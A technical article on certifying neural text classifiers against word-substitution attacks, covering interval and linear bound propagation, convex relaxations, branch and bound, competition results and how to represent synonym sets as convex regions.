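# Certified robustness for text models: why discrete inputs and attention layers resist convex relaxation

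## What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a computed bound that proves a neural network's prediction stays the same for every input in a stated set. Researchers began looking for such proofs after finding that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make an otherwise accurate network give a wrong answer. They developed most of the methods for image classifiers, where the changes are slight shifts in pixel values. In text, the changes are usually word substitutions.

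In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained several classifiers to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. One classifier correctly labelled a review negative when it contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

If four words in a short sentence each have two permitted synonyms, the sentence has 3⁴ = 81 versions, and a tester can run them all. But with the synonym lists that Jia and colleagues used, the median IMDB review has 10³¹ permitted versions, and the review with the most has 10²⁷¹. At a billion classifications per second, testing them all for the median review would take more than 10¹⁴ years.

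So testers sample the possible versions or search them for errors. Jia and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm that changes and recombines a population of 60 altered reviews over 40 rounds, looking for one that the model gets wrong. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that review, but failing to find one is only weak evidence of robustness, because the search tries a tiny fraction of the versions and only a proof can cover the rest.

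### The worst-case problem

Write $x$ for the original text, $y_0$ for its correct class and $f(x)_y$ for the score that the model gives to class $y$. The perturbation set $B(x)$ contains every changed input over which the prediction must hold. For word substitutions,

$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every position } i\},$$

where $S(x,i)$ lists the words allowed at position $i$, including the original one. For images, $B(x)$ is usually a small ball around the picture, for instance all pictures in which no pixel moves by more than some $\epsilon$.

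The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(\tilde{x}) = f(\tilde{x})_{y_0} - \max_{y \neq y_0} f(\tilde{x})_y .$$

While the margin stays positive, the model predicts $y_0$. Robustness on the whole set therefore comes down to one number, the worst case

$$m^* = \min_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} m(\tilde{x}).$$

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a systematic review of the field, states the same problem as one minimisation for each rival class. The smallest of those minima is $m^*$.

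Finding $m^*$ exactly usually takes too much computation, so a certificate proves a lower bound $L \leq m^*$ instead. If $L$ is positive, so is $m^*$, and no permitted change can flip the prediction. The difference $m^* - L$ is called the gap. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) uses a maximum and an upper bound instead, which is the same definition with the signs reversed.

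A certificate covers only the inputs in its perturbation set, and it is useful only if the changes in that set preserve meaning. A certificate over synonym swaps does not cover a review with an extra sentence. If the synonym lists allow "poor" to replace "good", a model can be certified only if its prediction ignores a real change of opinion.

### Why a failed certificate does not show a fragile model

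A bound is sound when it never understates the worst case, which here means that $L$ never exceeds $m^*$. A method is complete when, given enough time, it always either proves a true property or finds a counterexample. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) puts the distinction in terms of errors: a sound verifier misses no violation but may raise false alarms, while a complete one raises no false alarms. (Readers who go on to the literature should watch the labels. That survey counts a missed violation as a false negative; Li and colleagues treat a successful certification as the positive result, so for them the same mistake is a false positive.)

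Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since even a useless procedure that returns a lower bound of minus infinity for every input is sound. Completeness is computationally hard to achieve. Li and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, and the complete methods they review have worst-case running times that grow exponentially with network size. Most work on larger models therefore uses sound, incomplete methods.

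Suppose one classifier has a true worst-case margin of 0.4 on a review and another has a margin of −1.0. Only the first is robust there, but an incomplete method may return $L = -1.2$ for both. The user then cannot tell that the first failure comes from a loose bound, 1.6 below the true margin, and the second from a real weakness in the model. Ataei regards this as the central defect of existing verifiers for attention, which give no guarantee on how loose their bounds are.

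### Attacks and certificates bound the worst case from opposite sides

Training can aim at the worst case directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this idea the form that most later work uses. They choose the network's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} \mathrm{loss}(\theta, \tilde{x}, y) \Big].$$

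The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted input with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that loss. Problems of this form belong to robust optimisation, a field that Mądry and colleagues trace to the statistician Abraham Wald.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The attack repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moving it back into the permitted set whenever it leaves. To test the method's reliability, they restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. This is decent evidence, as they argue, that gradient attacks will not do much better, but they concede that there may be isolated points with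 a much higher loss that such attacks do not find.

The attack has even less basis in text, because a small step away from the vector for "found" lands on a point that matches no word. Jia and colleagues give this as the reason why adversarial training, as practised in vision, does not carry over to word substitutions, although they add that one could apply it after widening each set of word vectors into a continuous region. They used certified training instead, which minimises an upper bound on the inner maximum.

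Any altered input $x_{\text{att}}$ that an attack finds gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, and a certificate gives a lower one:

$$L \;\leq\; m^* \;\leq\; m(x_{\text{att}}).$$

Accuracy over a test set can be bounded in the same way. Robust accuracy is the share of examples on which the model is right for every permitted version. It is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. Jia and colleagues report both figures for a convolutional classifier on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Their certificates come from interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network.

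| How they trained the classifier | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random substitutions added to the training data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified training with IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy of the model in the middle row lies somewhere between 0.3% and 35.2%, and the experiment cannot narrow that range. A stronger attack might have lowered the upper figure, or the interval bounds might be very loose; Jia and colleagues allow for both. In the last row the two figures are close, partly because the model was trained with the same interval method used to certify it and so learned to suit the bound. The small gap is therefore not evidence that interval bounds are tight for text models in general. This training also reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

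Certificates had the practical advantage of speed. For the certifiably trained model, Jia and colleagues computed certificates for all 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

### The parts of a text model

A text model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a learned vector for each, called its embedding. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer architecture, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German and embeddings of 512 numbers. The transformer adds another vector to each embedding to mark the token's position. After that, the model computes with real numbers, and the text is discrete only in the sense that very few points in the embedding space are the embedding of a token.

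Much of the computation that follows is affine: a layer maps a vector $z$ to $Wz + b$, with a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that training has fixed. A convolutional layer is also affine, but it applies the same small set of weights to each window of neighbouring positions. Between affine layers sits an activation function, most simply the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which acts on each coordinate separately. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small example of what the combination can do. The network

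$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

computes the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. Once it is known which of the three units are active, everything in it is linear. Certification methods for such networks lean heavily on this property.

Attention does not have it. An attention head multiplies each token vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. Stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, these give the output

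$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. For a single position $i$ this unfolds into separate steps. The head takes the product of query $i$ with every key $j$ and divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which gives the scores $s_{ij}$. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_l e^{s_{il}}$. The output is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The scores decide where the head looks and the values are what it reads there.

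In a toy example, an attention head attends to two tokens with scores 1 and 0 and scalar values 2 and −1. The attention weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 1.19. If the second word is replaced by one with score 2 and value −3, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73 and the output drops to −1.66. The replacement changes both the word's weight and its value, which are multiplied together in the output. If the replaced word also supplies the query, as happens at its own position, the score itself is a product of two quantities that both change.

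A transformer runs several heads side by side and stacks many such layers, with a small ReLU network, or one with a similar activation, after each attention step. Two further operations hold the stack together. A residual connection adds the input of a sub-layer to its output, so the model computes $x + \mathrm{sublayer}(x)$. Layer normalisation, due to Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, rescales a vector by its own statistics:

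$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of $x$, $g$ and $b$ are a learned gain and bias, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues normalises after each residual addition, while GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, normalises before each sub-layer. Batch normalisation, an older method, takes its statistics from the training data, so it is an affine map once the network is trained. Layer normalisation recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for every input, so the divisor varies with the input and a certificate has to bound a quotient.

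### Two reasons usually given for the difficulty of text

Discrete text is hard to certify because there are so many combinations of words to check, and because most bounding methods are designed for continuous regions and have to fill the space between word vectors with points that no text can reach. Discreteness itself is usually the first reason given, but a finite set is in principle the easiest kind to check. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that perturbations are harder to produce for text than for images because text is discrete and because readers notice a changed word more readily than a changed pixel. Both points are about the attacker's work and don't show that discreteness makes certification harder.

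Attention is the second reason text models resist convex relaxation. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for this architecture and called self-attention its most challenging part. They named two obstacles. First, self-attention multiplies or divides two quantities that both vary, which makes bounds loose. Second, each position's output depends on every position's input, which mainly increases time and memory use. They reduced this overhead by changing the order in which they compute the bounds.

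Ataei disputes part of this account. He argues that the softmax, which many regard as the obstacle, is well behaved, and that the hardness comes from multiplying a varying query by the keys. He also proves that when the perturbation set is a list of token substitutions, an algorithm can efficiently find the exact worst case for a single head, whether or not the query varies, so discreteness helps in that setting. But a full model has many heads, 144 across 12 layers in GPT-2 small. After the first layer, the vector at each position depends on the tokens chosen at other positions, so the short list of possible vectors that made the single head tractable becomes exponentially long.

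## Certificates for networks of linear and convolutional layers

Certification works best for networks made of affine layers and ReLUs. In the 2026 round of the field's yearly competition, one program proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Such programs work through the network layer by layer, computing a set that contains every value each layer can produce. They lose precision when that set also includes values the layer cannot produce.

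### Passing a box through the network

IBP uses the simplest description, a box with limits $l_j$ and $u_j$ for every number in a layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed how far this crude idea can go. Write the box as a centre $\mu = (l+u)/2$ and a radius $r = (u-l)/2$. After an affine layer $Wz + b$, the new centre and radius are

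$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ takes the absolute value of every entry. The formula holds because the highest value of an output comes from pushing each input up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative.

A program can bound the output of a convolution by running the layer once on $\mu$, and once on $r$ with absolute weights and no bias, without writing out the matrix. The same method works for average pooling and residual additions, which are also affine. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval $[l,u]$ into $[\mathrm{ReLU}(l), \mathrm{ReLU}(u)]$. The whole certificate takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

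A tiny network shows the weakness. Let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

This is the absolute value of $x$, so the true maximum is 1. IBP bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1, which is exact, and then adds the two upper limits to get 2. No single $x$ makes both ReLUs equal 1, but the box includes that combination because it cannot represent the fact that one unit is off when the other is on. The same loss can occur at any affine layer that combines related numbers. For boxes, "affine layers are easy" therefore means only that the formula takes little compute and gives the exact range of each output over the box.

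### Triangles and linear bounds

Keeping track of $x$ avoids this. Suppose each number in a layer has lower and upper bounds that are linear functions of the input. An affine layer combines linear functions into another linear function without further approximation, so only the activation loses precision.

For a ReLU with input $z \in [l,u]$, there are three cases. If $l \geq 0$, the unit is always active and outputs $z$. If $u \leq 0$, it always outputs 0. Both are linear, so nothing is lost. If $l < 0 < u$, the unit is unstable: its graph bends at zero, and no single linear function matches it. The smallest convex set that contains this graph is a triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$:

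$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq z, \qquad y \leq \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The last inequality is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. Its largest error is $-ul/(u-l)$, at $z=0$. This is 0.5 for $z \in [-1,1]$ and 0.05 for $z \in [-0.1,0.1]$. The looseness of the final bound therefore depends mostly on how many units are unstable and how wide their ranges are.

Linear bound propagation keeps one line above the graph and one below. The upper line is the edge of the triangle just given. The lower line can be $\alpha z$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the small network, both ReLU inputs range over $[-1,1]$, so

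$$y \;\leq\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} \;=\; 1 .$$

The two $x$ terms cancel, so the bound is exact. IBP cannot use the cancellation because it has already replaced $x$ with its limits.

In deeper networks it pays to work backwards. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, starts from the margin, written as a linear function of the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient by its lower line and each one that has a negative coefficient by its upper line. It then substitutes the affine layer below, and repeats both steps until only the input remains:

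$$m(\tilde{x}) \;\geq\; a^{\top}\tilde{x} + \beta_0 \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \in B(x).$$

If no input coordinate moves by more than $\epsilon$, the smallest value of the right-hand side is $a^{\top}x + \beta_0 - \epsilon\|a\|_1$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The lines depend on each hidden unit's $l$ and $u$, so the program must first run the same procedure for the earlier layers.

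At first, each new architecture needed its own derivation. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated this work for any network that can be written as a graph of operations. Each operation needs only a local rule that returns valid linear bounds, and they prove that composing these rules gives a valid bound on the output. Their software handled a transformer. The method is therefore sound for attention as long as it has valid linear bounds for products and softmax, though the tightness of the result depends on how good those bounds are.

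The slope of each lower line can vary within a permitted range. CROWN picks 0 or 1 for each unstable unit, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope in the permitted range gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time.

### The dual problem and training on it

Using the whole triangle instead of two lines leads to a linear program, that is, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Take a network with one hidden layer, and write the margin against one rival class as $c^{\top}y + d$, where $c$ is the difference between the output weights of the two classes. The relaxed problem is

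$$\begin{aligned} p = \min_{\tilde{x},z,y}\; & c^{\top}y + d \\ \text{subject to}\;\; & \|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon, \quad z = W\tilde{x} + b, \quad (z_j,y_j) \in T_j . \end{aligned}$$

Here $\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any coordinate, and $T_j$ is the triangle of unit $j$, or a line segment if the unit is stable. Every real run of the network satisfies these constraints, so $p$ is at most the true worst case.

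To form the dual, choose a number $\nu_j$ for each hidden unit, add $\nu^{\top}(W\tilde{x} + b - z)$ to the objective, and drop the constraint $z = W\tilde{x}+b$. The added term is zero wherever the constraint held, so the new minimum cannot be higher than $p$. But the input and the hidden units now separate, and each part has a simple solution:

$$g(\nu) = d + \nu^{\top}(Wx+b) - \epsilon\|W^{\top}\nu\|_1 + \sum_j \min_{(z_j,y_j)\in T_j}\big(c_j y_j - \nu_j z_j\big).$$

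A linear function reaches its minimum over a triangle at one of the corners. For an unstable unit the last term is therefore

$$\min\{-\nu_j l_j,\; 0,\; (c_j-\nu_j)\,u_j\}.$$

For a stable unit the term is zero if one sets $\nu_j = c_j$ (always active) or $\nu_j = 0$ (always off).

So $g(\nu) \leq p \leq m^*$ for every $\nu$, where $m^*$ is here the worst margin against this one rival. This is weak duality, and it means that any feasible dual point is a certificate. Ataei relies on the same property for the more general conic programs that he applies to attention, where it also holds without further assumptions. But if a solver for the original minimisation stops early, the value it has reached may lie above $p$, so it proves nothing.

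For the small network, bounding $y$ from above means bounding $-y$ from below, so $c = (-1,-1)$. Setting $\nu = (0,0)$ gives $g = -2$, or $y \leq 2$, which is the IBP bound. Setting $\nu = (-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ gives $g = -1$, or $y \leq 1$, which is the exact bound. A poor choice such as $\nu = (-1,0)$ gives $y \leq 3$, which is valid but looser than the IBP bound.

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, avoided the solver by choosing a good $\nu$ directly. They set $\nu_j = s_j c_j$, where $s_j$ is 1 for an always-active unit, 0 for an inactive one, and $u_j/(u_j-l_j)$ for an unstable one. The bound then needs $W^{\top}\nu$. Backpropagation also scales each coordinate and multiplies by the transposed weights, but it scales unstable units by 0 or 1 instead of a fraction. In a deep network, the same two steps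 repeat down to the input. Choosing the dual variables this way gives the same bound as linear bound propagation with both lines given the slope $u_j/(u_j-l_j)$.

The bound is also differentiable in the network's weights, so gradient descent can train the network on it. Wong and Kolter computed the bound for every rival class and put the results into the ordinary classification loss in place of the true margins. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In one of their experiments, a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits had a proven error below 5.8% when no pixel could change by more than a tenth of its range. Computing $l$ and $u$ for the hidden units was the slow part, since the basic method needs a separate backward pass for each unit.

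### The single-neuron barrier

All these methods relax each activation separately. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that no such method can give a better bound than the linear program with all the triangles, because the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a unit's ReLU, given limits $l$ and $u$ for that unit. Taking the dual does not help, since the best dual bound equals $p$. Better limits on hidden units shrink the triangles, but the same argument applies to how those limits are computed.

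This matters because the linear program is not nearly exact. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve it for digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, some trained normally and some for robustness. They found that the exact solution did little to close the gap between the existing fast bounds and the strongest attacks. The remaining error came mostly from the relaxation, so optimising the slopes better could not remove it.

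A network with two inputs shows where the error comes from. Let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad x_1,x_2 \in [-1,1].$$

Each ReLU input ranges over $[-2,2]$, so IBP gives an upper bound of 4. The triangles give

$$\frac{x_1+x_2+2}{2} + \frac{x_1-x_2+2}{2} = x_1 + 2 \leq 3,$$

and the linear program reaches 3 at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. The true maximum is 2. At the point where the program reaches 3, both ReLU inputs equal 1 and each triangle permits an output of 1.5. Either output is allowed on its own, and nothing in the relaxation rules out both together.

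One remedy is to relax several units jointly. In this network the two outputs never add up to more than 2. Adding that single inequality makes the bound exact, but it concerns a pair of units, and no constraint on one unit can replace it. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) built a verifier on this idea in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, with joint constraints for small groups of units. The difficulty is that the number of possible groups explodes and each joint constraint takes work to compute. Xu and colleagues note that such refinements typically cost much more than ordinary linear bounds. (Semidefinite relaxations can get past the barrier too, by keeping products of units, although an overview by appliedAI puts their limit with standard solvers at a few thousand units.)

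The other remedy is branch and bound. The verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into one part where the unit's input is non-negative and one where it is non-positive. That ReLU is linear within each part, so it needs no triangle relaxation. For the network above, splitting on the first ReLU gives a bound of 2 where it is off but still 3 where it is on. Splitting the "on" part on the other ReLU gives 2 in both pieces, so three pieces prove the exact answer. A ReLU network with $n$ unstable units can need up to $2^n$ pieces, but in practice many pieces need no further splitting because their bound already proves the property.

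The best-known program of this kind, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds. When it splits on a unit with input $z_j \geq 0$, it subtracts $\beta z_j$, with some $\beta \geq 0$, from the quantity to be bounded from below. The subtraction cannot raise the quantity on that piece, so the bound is sound for every $\beta$, and the program searches for the $\beta$ that gives the highest bound. This is another use of weak duality, and it lets the program account for a split without calling a linear-programming solver and process many pieces at once on a graphics processor. Newer versions combine the two remedies by also adding constraints that link several units.

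### Certified accuracy on images in 2025 and 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) contains the latest figures, including results for six convolutional networks trained for certification. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has somewhat larger ones in 200 classes. A radius of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

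| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

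Because of the undecided images, we can't yet tell which network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the narrower one. At 8/255 the uncertainty is little more than a percentage point, so the low scores there are due to the networks and not the verifier.

The networks in the table are much less accurate on ordinary images than conventionally trained ones, even though their guarantees cover changes that people barely notice. Conventionally trained networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with about 84% for the networks trained for the smaller radius and 57% for those trained for the larger one.

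How much of this cost is unavoidable is hard to say, because researchers have usually reported one setting per method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched systematically for the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. Most methods improved on their published results once properly tuned. With all of them tuned, the progress of recent years looked much smaller than the papers had claimed, especially at larger radii. No method won everywhere. SABR, which passes a small box placed around an attack point through the network instead of the full box, tended to be better where ordinary accuracy was high. MTL-IBP, which trained the networks in the table, gave stronger guarantees. Its loss is a weighted average,

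$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}},$$

of the upper bound that IBP gives and the loss under a gradient attack (the weight $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the slopes in α-CROWN).

The best training methods all rely on IBP, even though it is the loosest bound in this section. Training adjusts the network so that IBP gives useful bounds for it, as with the film-review classifier of Jia and colleagues. A tighter verifier can then check the finished network.

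On ImageNet's full-size photographs, the largest certified models use a different guarantee. They limit the Lipschitz constant $K$, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If the sign of a single score $f(x)$ decides between two classes, no change to the input shorter than $|f(x)|/K$ can flip the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method needs only one ordinary run of the network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled it to models with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at radius 1.

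That radius measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, so it cannot be compared with the radii in the table. In a picture with 150,528 colour values scaled between 0 and 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly moves each value by only about two thirds of a brightness step, but a change of the same length could take a single value from black to white. Hu and colleagues also left out attention, writing that it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". They instead mix information between positions by shifting parts of the image features sideways.

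### What verifiers can handle: VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP measures verifiers rather than networks. For each task, a program receives a network, a property and a time limit. It earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen programs, up from the eight teams recorded the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN won. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, finished close behind.

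The largest network was VGG-16, a classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. On residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it settled 160 of 200 tasks for CIFAR-100 and 177 of 200 for TinyImageNet. The organisers had made these sets harder by removing the images that plain CROWN could verify. Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty, because the radius, the number of inputs that vary and the way the network was trained matter at least as much.

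One set of tasks involves text, but the proofs cover only a small classifier, not the existing language model that turns each sentence into a vector. The classifier has 128 hidden ReLUs, and the verifier checks it over boxes in a 30-dimensional space of these vectors. The tasks still give a clean measure of what branch and bound adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses a gradient attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, found all 662 counterexamples, as α,β-CROWN did, but completed only 161 of the 418 proofs.

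Ladner and colleagues found incorrect or unsupported answers even from these verifiers, one from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The methods are proven sound, but the programs that implement them have bugs and compute with rounded numbers. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

Attention appears mainly in a set of small vision transformers, which apply it to patches of CIFAR-10 images. They have two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters, about 1/1,800 as many as VGG-16. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the tasks, deliberately made the models this small and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation so that the verifier would not have to bound a varying divisor. At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties and Vibecheck proved 111. Another entry, ACT, reported proofs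 of all 200 and received the top score. This result calls for caution because the designers had removed nearly every image for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the tasks may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. On other tasks, the organisers counted ten incorrect or unsupported answers from ACT.

(A second set of tasks includes some transformer-based image generators, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 tasks, but only five input numbers vary there.)

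Branch and bound helps less with attention than with ReLUs. A single split makes a ReLU linear, which removes its relaxation error. The products and exponentials in attention remain non-linear on both halves of a split, so further splitting reduces their error but never eliminates it.

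## Turning word substitutions into a set of vectors

The methods of the last section need a region of vectors, but word substitutions are given as a list of permitted words. Applying the methods to text therefore requires first choosing a region that contains the vectors of all those words, with as little extra space as possible.

### Counting the permitted sentences

Jia and colleagues allow up to eight substitutes per word, so each list $S(x,i)$ has at most nine entries, counting the original. They take a word's nearest neighbours in a "counter-fitted" vector space, which its makers adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. The choice at one position does not restrict the choice at another, so the sizes of the lists multiply:

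$$|B(x)| = \prod_i |S(x,i)| .$$

If each of ten words has eight substitutes, there are nine options per position, counting the original word, and $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible sentences. At a billion classifications per second, testing them all would take 3.5 seconds, but with twenty such words it would take 385 years. Real substitution lists are often shorter. Nearly half of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary of Jia and colleagues have no substitute.

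A limit on the number of changes shrinks the set a great deal. If an attacker may replace at most $\delta$ of $n$ words, each with eight substitutes, the count is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\delta} \binom{n}{k}\, 8^k .$$

For ten words and three changes this gives 64,401 sentences, few enough to test one by one.

A model can also resist substitutions without any bounds if it gives every word the same vector as its substitutes, because then no substitution can change its output. But substitution is not transitive, and chains of near-synonyms soon connect words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that merging along such chains would put 19,122 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) tried this grouping on the IMDB film reviews and still reached 71.3% accuracy,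 with or without an attacker. Any certified model has to beat that figure to justify the extra work of computing bounds.

### Why pixel methods do not fit a list of words

A small ball or box around an image reasonably describes what an attacker may do, because every point in it is still an image. But word vectors have gaps between them, and a word's substitutes need not be its nearest neighbours in the classifier's vector space. A small ball around the vector for "found" may contain no other word, in which case a proof over that ball does not cover "discovered". A ball large enough to reach the farthest substitute contains a lot of empty space and perhaps some words that are not substitutes.

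A gradient can still help to rank the words on a list. HotFlip, an attack that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, estimates the effect of replacing word $w$ by $w'$ as

$$\big(\phi(w') - \phi(w)\big)^{\top} \nabla \mathrm{loss},$$

where $\phi(w)$ is the vector of $w$ and the gradient is the one at the original word. This treats the loss as a straight line all the way from one word to the other. The estimate is good for a short step, but a substitution can be a long one, so HotFlip can miss the worst choice.

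### Ball, box and convex hull

Researchers have used three kinds of region around a word. The ball contains every vector within some distance of the original embedding. The box contains every vector whose coordinates all lie between the lowest and highest values found among the permitted words:

$$l_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j .$$

The convex hull contains only weighted averages of the permitted embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_m$:

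$$\Big\{ \sum_{j=1}^m w_j v_j \;:\; w_j \geq 0,\; \sum_{j=1}^m w_j = 1 \Big\} .$$

The possible weight vectors $w$ form the probability simplex. Each corner of the simplex puts all the weight on one word.

The difference is easiest to see when the $m$ candidates are one-hot vectors, each with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Each candidate's coordinates sum to 1, and averaging preserves this, so the coordinates of every point in the hull also sum to 1. The box lets each coordinate vary independently from 0 to 1, so the sum can be anything from 0 to $m$. It contains the all-zero vector, which represents no word, and the all-one vector, which represents all $m$ words at once. A ball around one candidate needs radius $\sqrt{2}$ to reach the others, and within that ball the sum ranges from $1-\sqrt{2m}$ to $1+\sqrt{2m}$.

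| Region around nine one-hot candidates | Range of the sum of coordinates |
|---|---|
| The candidates themselves | 1 |
| Convex hull | 1 |
| Smallest box | 0 to 9 |
| Ball that reaches every candidate | −3.2 to 5.2 |

The same thing happens with real embeddings, which are dense vectors. If the columns of a matrix $E$ are the candidate embeddings, every point in their convex hull is $Ew$ for some $w$ in the simplex. A box in a 300-dimensional embedding space can have $2^{300}$ corners, but at most nine points in it are permitted words.

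The hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the candidates. Finding its faces in a high-dimensional space takes a lot of computation, but the weights make this unnecessary. In a sentence, each position gets its own weights. Ten positions with nine candidates each need 90 weights and ten equations, which exactly describe the convex hull of all 3.5 billion sentences. *NLP Verification* (2024), which places similar shapes around the vectors of whole sentences, warns against saving time by approximating the hull from the inside, because such regions contain almost no sentences. An inner approximation would also make a certificate unsound for the words it leaves out.

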